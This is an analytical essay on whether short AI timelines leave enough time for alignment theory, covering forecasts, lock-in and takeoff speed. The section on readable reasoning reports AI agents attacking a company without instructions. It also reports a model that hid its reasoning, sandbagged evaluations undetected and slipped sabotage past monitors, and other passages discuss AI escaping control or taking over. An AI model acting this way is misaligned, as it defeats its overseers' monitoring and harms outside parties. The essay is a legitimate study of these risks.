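# Crunch Time, Takeoff Speed and the Argument That Short AI Timelines Leave No Time for Alignment Theory

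## The argument that alignment theory has no time left

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Most people who work on it run experiments on today's language models. They train a model, look for unwanted behaviour, and try to remove it or catch it in use. Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical side of the field. Theorists ask what it means for a system to have a goal, how a reasoner far more capable than its makers would make decisions, and what could justify trusting such a reasoner. Agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that studies what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are, mostly doesn't study present-day AI systems. Such work may take many years to become useful, and in the 2020s this became a common complaint against it. Critics argued that powerful AI was coming soon and theory was slow, so theory would be ready too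 late to matter.

### Two slow problems

Textbook decision theory assumes an agent who stands outside the world, works out what each action would bring and picks the best. An AI program is part of the world it reasons about, and it may be able to read its own code. Suppose such a program can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It searches for proofs of what each choice would bring and takes the note with the larger proven gain. One statement it might try to prove is "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If it found a proof, it would take the five and not the ten. The statement would then be true, because formal logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. The program can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if the statement has a proof, the statement is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb,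 a formal system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. A proof of the statement therefore exists, and a program that finds it before any rival proof takes the five dollars.

Theorists have patches for this toy case, but no general account of how a reasoner should think about an action it won't take. Such an account would be useful to anyone trying to predict the choices of a system that knows its own code.

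The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, works on a problem closer to neural networks. Suppose an AI system does something catastrophic on one input in a trillion. Testers who try a million random inputs have about one chance in a million of seeing it, yet a system that handles a trillion requests will do it about once. ARC's mathematicians want to estimate such probabilities from the internal structure of the network, without waiting for a test to hit the bad input. They draw on the way number theorists guess at things they cannot prove. Near a large number *n*, about one number in ln *n* is prime. If the primality of *n* and of *n* + 2 were independent, about one *n* in (ln *n*)² would start a pair of twin primes. The two are not quite independent (if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2), and correcting for this gives a formula that fits the known counts very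 well, though nobody has proved it. ARC wants a similar general procedure that treats the quantities inside a computation as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and then corrects the estimate. Whether such a procedure can work for networks of realistic size is an open question.

Nobody can reliably predict when either problem will be solved. Researchers cannot speed up the work simply by hiring more people, since each step usually has to wait for the one before it.

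### The argument, premise by premise

A timeline forecast is a prediction of when AI will reach some named level of ability. Forecasters usually spread probability over many future years and quote the median, the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level. In what follows, A is the number of years until AI arrives, and S is the number of years of step-by-step work, at human pace, that alignment theory still needs. The full argument has six premises.

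1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive in about A years.
2. Alignment theory needs S more years before anyone can use it, and S is larger than A.
3. The time in which theory can help ends when transformative AI arrives.
4. Until then, research runs at human speed.
5. Unfinished theory is worth little.
6. Other safety work would make better use of the same people and money.

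So alignment theory is a poor use of effort now.

### Who argues this way

The best-known group to reason this way is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found and that once sponsored alignment theory itself. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and turned to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. By the end of 2020 its leaders judged that the newer research had "largely failed". In its strategy update of early 2024, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field could progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It would still fund some technical research, but with less hope that such work "will have time to bear fruit" unless governments gave the field more time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the same reason for the new strategy, saying that the organisation had grown more pessimistic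 about solving alignment "in time" and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI.

Those statements cover all alignment research, including experiments. MIRI (2024) singled out theory that June, when it announced in its newsletter that its agent foundations team would leave to work independently. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set up the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". A MIRI staff member, answering questions about the newsletter on LessWrong, said more mildly that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it, though he thought it good that the research existed. By December, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research as a whole, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

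In its version of premise 6, that other work is a better use of effort, MIRI therefore favors diplomacy and public persuasion over theory. It does not favor experiments on language models, which it also expects to fail. Part of MIRI's position does not depend on timelines. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance it. On that view, S is enormous for any researcher now alive, and ten extra years would not change much.

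In another footnote to the update, a MIRI colleague named Lisa disagreed, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could contribute to theoretical frameworks useful to regulators. Theory could then be useful well before it produced a finished solution. One reader who replied to the update disputed premise 2, the claim that theory needs more time than is left. The reader guessed that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Conceptual progress can also come suddenly after long confusion, as when Einstein dropped the ether after physicists had spent decades looking for it. This is a fair point about how little anyone knows of S, but it does not make S small. Plenty of scientific problems have stayed confusing for a century,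 and nobody can tell in advance whether alignment is one of them.

The bluntest case for premise 6 comes from a commenter called Charbel-Raphaël, who was replying to Vladimir Nesov's post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). If only months or a few years remain, Charbel-Raphaël wrote, every hour spent on deep theory is an hour taken from testing and monitoring present systems, or from governance. He put the loss in usefulness at "probably a factor of 10". He also suspected that present agent foundations work might be heading in the wrong direction, in which case handing it to future AI researchers would entrench a mistake, and that theorists have an obvious motive for finding reasons why their field still matters.

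The factor of ten is a guess, and he offers no calculation for it. The comparison also depends on what each researcher would otherwise do. A logician who would be of little use in a machine-learning laboratory gives up less by staying in theory than an engineer does by moving into it.

### The premises that go unstated

Most statements of the argument include only the premises that AI is near (1), theory is far from ready (2) and something else is more urgent (6). The premises that the time for theory ends when transformative AI arrives (3), that research stays at human speed until then (4) and that half a theory is nearly worthless (5) are left implicit in the phrases "in time" and "the relevant timeframes". Without them the conclusion does not follow. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose transformative AI is two years away and theory needs fifteen.

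Suppose first that premise 3 is false, because people can still correct how AI systems behave for twenty years after arrival. Theorists who work at an ordinary human pace then finish in year fifteen, seven years before the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The deadline for their work is that point rather than arrival.

If premise 4 is the false one, the work takes less than fifteen years. If AI tools made every step of it ten times faster from today, the theory would be ready in eighteen months, half a year before arrival.

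Premise 5 matters even if no one ever finishes the theory. Two years of work might produce a clear statement of the problem and a list of dead ends, and if those are useful to whoever takes up the work next, the effort has achieved something. Nesov disputes this premise, arguing that AIs doing research could take over an unfinished agenda.

A slight failure of premise 3 or 4 would not leave enough time for alignment theory. With these numbers, the deadline has to move back by at least thirteen years if nothing speeds the research up, or the research has to go at least seven and a half times faster if nothing extends the deadline. Smaller failures of both premises can together be enough. So the argument can be wrong as stated and still be nearly right, and how nearly depends on quantities that its defenders seldom give.

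MIRI holds premise 3 because it expects smarter-than-human systems, if built with anything like present knowledge, to escape control and cause human extinction. That would leave little time for anyone to do research after the systems arrive. A reader who doubts this expectation can accept every date in MIRI's forecasts and still reject the conclusion.

A further difficulty, which the numbered form hides, is that nobody knows A. A person who thinks AI most likely in two years may still give some chance to twenty. David Manheim, a researcher who commented in support of Nesov, complained that people treat their most likely outcome as certain, and so undervalue research that would be worth a great deal if the outcome were different. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a note explaining a $25,000 grant to a programme for basic alignment research, makes a similar allowance for some of that research, which has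 a low chance of paying off but might be critical if there is more time than the funder expects. If theory pays off only when A exceeds S, and the chance of that is one in five, then short timelines cut its expected value to a fifth of what it would be with ample time. Whether a fifth is enough depends on premise 6.

### Forecasts in 2026, and what they forecast

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area. The median answer was nine years away and the mean was 14.6 years, with one respondent saying 52. The best-known forecasts of late 2026 are far shorter.

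The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the dates only slightly but changed the method. The older method started from the length of coding task that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would amount to an Automated Coder. The new one starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The forecasters estimate how long the extra speed takes to double, and extend that curve to the speed-up they would expect from an Automated Coder.

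METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then estimated in a report that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by that month. All of them now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" is likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their simple extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Among the model runs that reproduced the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

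They wrote quickly, acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, and reached no firm view on why the earlier model had been wrong. Their largest single piece of evidence is an estimate with a wide range, and at the bottom of that range the surprise would be much smaller. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change is in the right direction and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the whole method and compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's chart would imply. Real research is messier than a benchmark, which needs tasks that a machine can mark.

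Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, continually updates a forecast date for each of several questions about AGI. The dates below are from late July.

| Forecaster (2026) | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated Coder: a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
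| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

These forecasts are for different milestones. In a section of his post headed "Time Until What?", Mowshowitz separates, among others, the time until AI has taken over AI research, the time until AI has some large effect on the physical world and the time until the point of no return. An Automated Coder could exist while people still chose every experiment. The stricter Metaculus question requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay its date without affecting how soon AI does research. The relevant milestone for the argument about theory is AI that can do most AI research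 on its own. The closest match in the table is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which differs from the transformation of the world in premise 1. That transformation might follow quickly or slowly.

But part of the spread is real disagreement. Lifland and colleagues and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the same milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is more likely than not to arrive in 2027. Naam's view is further from theirs. He thinks the gap between such forecasts and what AI does in real research work widens every month, which would delay the milestone.

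Whether premise 2 is true depends on whose forecast is right. If AI that can do research arrives in 2027, A is about one year, and hardly anyone thinks theory will be ready by then. If it is as far off as the outlier in MIRI's poll put AGI, theorists who need fifteen years will have decades more than that.

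## When it becomes too late: arrival, the point of no return and lock-in

Premise 3, that theory can help only until transformative AI arrives, assumes that a forecast of when AI will have certain abilities is also a forecast of when people will stop being able to affect the outcome. The two dates may be years apart, and either may come first.

### The point of no return

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, wrote a short post for people planning their careers, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. People with short timelines often avoid plans that take many years to produce results, because AI may have taken over by then. Kokotajlo agreed with the caution but thought they should count to the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it by much. He called this the point of no return, and thought it might come years before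 the milestones that forecasters often name, such as the world economy doubling in four years.

In one of his three examples, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it isolated from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon have their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The rivals will release their agents, and only the first company's equally unaligned system is strong enough to oppose them. The takeover might then last for years, but nothing anyone did in that time would change the outcome.

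In another example, nothing superhuman exists yet. Weak, specialised AI systems are used throughout the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the methods for aligning them. So many people make money from them that any proposal to slow down fails. Safety researchers wish they had done more sooner, or had built a political movement while there was less opposition.

The remaining example requires even less capable AI, good at persuasion and little else. The factions with the most money and data use it until people treat every question as tribal and no government or AI company can take AI risk seriously. Alternatively, safety researchers fall out with one another or get worse at finding out what is true.

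If arrival means AI that can do most AI research on its own, the company with the boxed agent is at or past arrival, while the other two situations could come well before it. The three situations also differ in what a finished theory of alignment could do. The company with the boxed agent lacks what theorists are trying to provide, and a theory finished in the final month would help it greatly if its rivals used the theory too. In the world of weak AI systems, a cheap method might spread despite the opposition, but an expensive one would not. Where persuasion has ruined public debate, people might not read even a complete theory.

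Kokotajlo closed with a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worst effects of climate change could come long after people have passed the point of no return, so Ord advised focusing on "the time of action", when someone can still do something, rather than the time of the event.

The case against slow research is stronger if the point of no return comes before arrival. Zvi Mowshowitz still framed the worry this way six years later. In *AI #194* (November 2026), he saw a substantial risk of passing the point of no return in 2027, though he also told readers to be ready for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal. He reported that Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, saw a "material risk" of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano's estimate is for the takeover itself,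 so on Kokotajlo's reasoning the last chance to prevent it would come sooner.

### If influence drains away gradually

Kokotajlo conceded in the last paragraph of his post that people might lose their influence over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. One critic thought this should have been the main point, and used a falling ball to explain why. When it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what there is to catch it with. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum (kilogram-metres per second) every second. A net that can hold 19.6 units can therefore catch it during the first two seconds but not afterwards, and a net twice as strong can catch it during the first four.

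Influence over AI is much more complicated than the motion of a falling ball, and the critic doubted that any single event would mark when things went wrong. A pessimist could say that humanity lost some of its chance when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on alignment.

Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a particular group and the influence they have now, so it could not already lie in the past. That definition is good enough for someone choosing a project today, but it has the odd consequence that people in 2030 with only a tenth of today's influence would measure their losses from that tenth and find their own point of no return still ahead.

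Another reader pointed out that although people may lose influence each year, they also learn more about what they are trying to influence. This matters for theory because theorists in 2026 are working on systems that nobody has seen. A theorist who starts five years later has less time but may waste a smaller share of it.

The critic seems right that no single date exists after which everything is too late. But a particular kind of work can still have a deadline, because specifying the work makes clear what it would be too late to do. For alignment theory, the deadline is the last date on which a usable theory could still change how developers build or correct the AI systems that decide the outcome. That date depends on what else people do. If governments gained the power to halt AI development, as MIRI wants, the deadline for theory would be later.

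Even this deadline may be a gradual loss of influence rather than a sudden one, which would change the conclusion of the argument against theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the usefulness of a finished theory falls in a straight line from its full value today to nothing in ten years. A theory that takes eight years would keep 20% of its value, and one that takes four years would keep 60%. If the value instead dropped to nothing at year five, the eight-year theory would be worthless and the four-year theory would keep its full value. A gradual loss therefore makes long projects look better than a sudden loss does, and makes short projects look worse. The rest of this section treats the deadline as a single date because the calculations are simpler, but a gradual loss is probably closer to the truth.

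### The length of the window

The time between arrival and the deadline is the window, and W is its length in years. Arrival is A years away, so the deadline is A + W years away. If the deadline comes before arrival, W is negative. Theorists who work at an ordinary human pace, and who need S more years, finish in time only if

S ≤ A + W.

Premise 3 sets W to zero. But if AI arrives in three years and the deadline comes one year earlier, then A is 3, W is −1, and theorists have two years, a third less than the arrival forecast implies. If arrival were twenty years away, a deadline one year earlier would shorten their time by only a twentieth.

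When the timeline is short, W matters more than A. If AI that can do research arrives one year from now, the deadline is today with a W of −1 year and eleven years away with a W of ten years. People press the argument that theory has no time hardest when they forecast short timelines, which is also when the argument depends most on W. Yet forecasters put far more work into estimating A. When W is positive but short, it resembles the final window that the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra describes, in which AI does much of the research while people can still steer it.

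To estimate W, one has to ask what could cause the deadline. The usual answer is lock-in, a state in which people can no longer practically reverse a choice about AI or about the values that guide it. Definitions vary. *What is lock-in* includes a broad one, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel has a much narrower one, which requires a single decision-maker at the head of the whole world. For a theorist with a deadline, the more practical test is whether the people who wanted to apply the theory could still do so with an effort that someone would be willing to make. The answer differs for technical choices, institutions and values.

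### An early case: reasoning that people can read

It could become too late before arrival if every leading developer had built on some training method or network design before theorists could show what was wrong with it. The best recent candidate is a choice that could affect whether people can read an AI system's reasoning.

In 2024 OpenAI introduced a technique that trained its models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. This made the models better at hard problems and let people look for signs that a model was about to do something harmful. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so, and much of what investigators learned about the attack came from reading the agents' chains of thought. But a chain of thought may leave out part of what drives a model's behaviour. Korbak, Balesni,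 Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this opportunity for monitoring fragile and asked developers to consider how each design decision would affect it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. These results came largely from tests in which people had asked for evasion. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI regards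 Astra as the better-aligned model.

Part of the change probably comes from Astra's design. A standard language model passes information through a stack of layers once for each piece of text it writes. In a looped model, information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model does more computation before it writes anything. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026) gives the example of a 100-layer network that runs through its layers twice, and might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer one while needing less memory. It also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next-best model. If that model got a task right half the time, Astra would get it right about 90% of the time.

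OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the company had limited the looping, and that the number of successive steps used to produce each piece of text was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several experts quoted in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If OpenAI makes the technique respectable, competitors may take it further, until nobody can read the reasoning at all. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

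OpenAI could technically reverse the looping by training its next model without loops, and it would need nobody's permission. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives two examples of early choices about the internet that lasted: TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, and Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A computer that stopped using TCP/IP would lose contact with the rest of the network, whereas an AI company that stopped using loops would only pay more for computing power. That extra cost could still deter the company if its competitors kept using loops.

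A later OpenAI paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026), makes reversal look harder. It traced the decline to several causes. Models that predict text better, even before any training in reasoning, can do more without writing out their reasoning, and some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, can give the model more control over what it writes, and so can training on text that other models produced. The researchers called their two measures imperfect proxies but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale up. If so, removing the loops would restore only part of what people could read before. Developers might have to accept a less capable model to restore the rest, and few would.

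Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, among them Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the first two names on the 2025 paper that argued for preserving readable reasoning. The three had been pressing for industry-wide commitments, and Korbak believes this is why OpenAI dismissed him. OpenAI says that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns and that the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. The industry has no agreed standard, so each company has to decide on its own what it will give up to keep reasoning readable.

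This is a plausible example of a choice becoming harder to undo each year, but a weaker example of a deadline for theory. ARC's attempt to estimate rare failures from a network's internal structure doesn't depend on the network writing readable notes, and neither does a general account of how an agent should reason about its own choices. Without those notes, people lose a way to catch misbehaving AI systems before theory is ready. That makes a loss of control more likely, and so may bring the deadline nearer, but it does not make a finished theory useless.

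### Do developers ever settle on a method?

One can also doubt that technical choices lock in at all, because AI developers constantly replace their methods. Written reasoning became central to the leading models in 2024, and by 2026 OpenAI had redesigned its models to need less of it. At this pace, a mistake in the methods of 2026 might be gone by 2028 without any help from theorists. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the order in which AI designs and applications appear is not fully inevitable, so people may be able to influence it.

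I find this persuasive about particular techniques, and much less so about what lies underneath them.

A looped model is still a transformer, the same basic network design as its predecessors, and developers still build it by training a very large network on text and then rewarding it for good results. Most of the yearly changes build on that foundation, and they consistently make models cheaper and more capable. They would therefore not much help a theorist who could show that a different foundation would be safer but slower or more expensive.

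The turnover also hurts theory that is fitted too closely to current systems, since a proof about this year's design may barely apply to next year's. It does less harm to agent foundations, which is not about any particular design. An early deadline for technical choices is therefore possible but far from certain, since it would require a technical foundation that is both unsafe and too profitable to abandon.

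### Laws, institutions and who holds power

Institutions lock in at many different times. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and they argue that some chances to prepare will close before that progress begins. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now. They will probably reach major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

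Institutions are also slow. After Pfizer and BioNTech announced the results of their COVID vaccine trial, the American drug regulator took almost a month to hold the meeting that led to emergency approval, partly because it must give fifteen days' public notice. If technology moved ten times faster, a one-month delay would see as much change as ten months do now. AI could draft a treaty in an afternoon, but governments would still need time to agree to it.

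Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share. Such agreements therefore stop being possible at about the time superintelligence arrives, or a little before, when the winner becomes obvious.

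The most dangerous institutional change is a seizure of power by people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI with willing human helpers needs less ability of its own. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may desert. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, this check would disappear. Asking a later, wiser AI to restore the balance would not help, because the people who had seized power would control it.

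A lead in wealth could become permanent without a coup. In one toy model, the economy grows faster than exponentially, with size *e* to the power *t*ⁿ at time *t*, where *n* is greater than 1. One group is ahead on the same curve by a fixed time *c*, so its economy is larger by a factor of *e* to the power (*t* + *c*)ⁿ − *t*ⁿ. With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the leader's economy is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2. The laggard falls further behind even though it follows the same path. With ordinary exponential growth (*n* = 1), the ratio would stay constant.

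People can usually repeal a law, though it may take decades, while a seizure of power with an automated army might be impossible to undo. Alignment theory could still be useful after either one. A group that had taken over a country would want its AI systems to do what it intended, and might pay theorists well to help, but everyone else would lose any say in whose intentions the systems served.

### A late case: values that stop changing

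AI could make it easier for regimes to keep their supporters loyal and their principles intact, which has always been hard. A government could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, much as a written constitution outlives its drafters. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention commitments that machines would keep enforcing after both sides regret them, and technology that could let people make their own or their children's beliefs permanent.

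Riedel defines value lock-in as a state in which a single decision-making agency stands at the top of the world order and its values do not change. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that originates on Earth. *AGI and Lock-In*, which he later wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make such a state technically feasible. Computers can copy a detailed statement of values without errors, and institutions staffed by AGI could pursue those values for millions of years or more.

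That argument is about what is feasible, not whether anyone would reach such a position. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a Cold Takes post, counted lock-in among the weakest points of the blog's own case that this century may be the most important in history, and called its treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". Lock-in would require rivals to lose or agree to merge, and later generations to have no way out. All of this takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology for shaping human preferences to come late in the period of rapid progress, so lock-in by that route could happen years after arrival and leave W large.

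A regime can copy a perfectly loyal model only if someone knows how to make one. Alignment theory might supply that knowledge, and its success would then help bring about lock-in. People could also lock in values by accident if they handed control to a system whose goals they had failed to set.

### Which deadline comes first

A late value lock-in gives theorists a long time to work only if nothing else makes it too late sooner. Suppose AI arrives in three years. The dates below are invented.

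| What makes a finished theory useless | W | Years left for theory |
|---|---|---|
| Developers commit to an unsafe foundation a year before arrival | −1 | 2 |
| AI systems escape control as soon as they arrive | 0 | 3 |
| AI systems slip out of human control two years later | 2 | 5 |
| Values lock in fifteen years after arrival | 15 | 18 |

A theory that needs fifteen years arrives in time only in the last row. If each of the three earlier events has an independent 30% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The events are probably not independent, since an unsafe foundation would make an escape more likely. If they tend to occur together, the chance of avoiding all three is higher than 34%, and it reaches 70% if they always occur together.

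## Takeoff speed and the time between arrival and the deadline

The length of the window depends heavily on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If AI takes ten years to go from matching a company's researchers to outclassing them all, people have ten years to study systems increasingly like the ones they fear. If it takes three months, little of the theory still unfinished when AI reaches human level will be ready in time to use.

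A takeoff and the window begin together but need not end together. If AI became very good at persuasion early on, the deadline could fall in the middle of a takeoff. People might also stay in charge for years after a takeoff ended, if the resulting systems obeyed them. But a long window with a short takeoff would take that kind of luck, so estimating W requires estimating takeoff speed first.

### How to measure a takeoff

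In an early essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord described takeoff speed as the time between the first AI of near-human level and one that far exceeds people in almost every area. A fast takeoff might last months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. Most people still mean roughly this, but the definition is imprecise because people would disagree about when AI had reached either level.

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy grows today. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement over takeoff speed is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. He expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then.

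Economic history contains at least one possible precedent for a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for past doublings of world output that came without a slower doubling first. One may have happened around 9000 BC, when agriculture began, though the records are sparse. The 300 years after 1300 do not quite qualify, because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years before 1200.

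The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* pointed out that the test goes wrong if AI improves gradually but barely affects the economy until late. In a reply, a reader worked out when that would happen. Suppose AI workers can replace human ones perfectly, human output stays at 100 units a year, and AI output triples annually. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 units to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, the total rose from about 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output would make this a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI made only 12.5 units. The total would have grown little over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

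In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objected to using economic growth to measure takeoff speed at all, because the point of no return might come before growth accelerates. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of Yudkowsky's comments on the 2018 essay and the argument that followed, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. He argued that regulators would stop AI from building houses, and would approve a vaccine no faster if AI designed it in an hour instead of a day. Takeoff would then count as fast under Christiano's test even if AI had matched human researchers for a decade, giving theorists that decade to work.

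Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures takeoff by what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Davidson counts the time from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. This avoids the trouble with regulators, but the count may start well before arrival. AI could reach the 20% threshold without being able to run a research project, and the measured takeoff would then be longer than the time between arrival and the deadline.

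The AI Futures Project measures the intervals between milestones in AI research, beginning with the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. This measure is the closest to W because arrival is also a milestone in AI research. In the project's November forecasts, the Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that can automate all white-collar work have a fair chance of arriving within the same year.

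### Takeoff, timelines and the spread of AI

A timeline forecast is about a date and a takeoff forecast is about a duration, so two people can agree on one and disagree on the other. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates each separately, along with diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and thinks there is a 50% chance it will exist by 2034. His other estimates all start from when AGI arrives.

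| Time from AGI until | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
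| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander's median estimate for AI's diffusion is longer than his median for its reaching genius level, so he thinks AI will probably surpass the best human minds before most offices have finished adopting earlier AI. He bases the diffusion estimate on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs, and on signs that AI is spreading faster.

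The last row is effectively an estimate of W, though his AGI is not quite the same as AI that can do most AI research. He calls the number a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others", and the spread from 3 to 50 years reflects how uncertain he is. In the scenario he thinks most likely, AGI comes in 2031 and the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Theorists who started in 2027 would then have ten to fifteen years, rather than the four they would have if their time ended when AGI arrived.

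### Which date stays fixed

Whether a slow takeoff would give alignment theory more time, as people often say, depends on what they compare it with. The example below uses invented dates, each at the start of the year, and treats superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as the deadline.

| Scenario | Arrival | Superintelligence | Years from arrival to deadline | Years from 2027 to deadline |
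|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, late arrival | 2033 | 2034 | 1 | 7 |
| Slow takeoff | 2029 | 2034 | 5 | 7 |
| Fast takeoff, early arrival | 2029 | 2030 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose first that superintelligence arrives in 2034 regardless of takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, AI able to do research arrives in 2029 rather than 2033, so it can help with the research for five years instead of one. A theorist working at human pace has seven years either way, and a theory that needs eight is late in both cases.

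Suppose that arrival is fixed at 2029, and that the deadline is 2030 if takeoff is fast and 2034 if it is slow. A slow takeoff then gives theorists four more years, even if AI gives them no help. A theory that needs five years of human work would be finished in time only if takeoff is slow.

Both comparisons use the same slow takeoff but different fast ones, and people who argue about takeoff speed seldom say which fast takeoff they mean.

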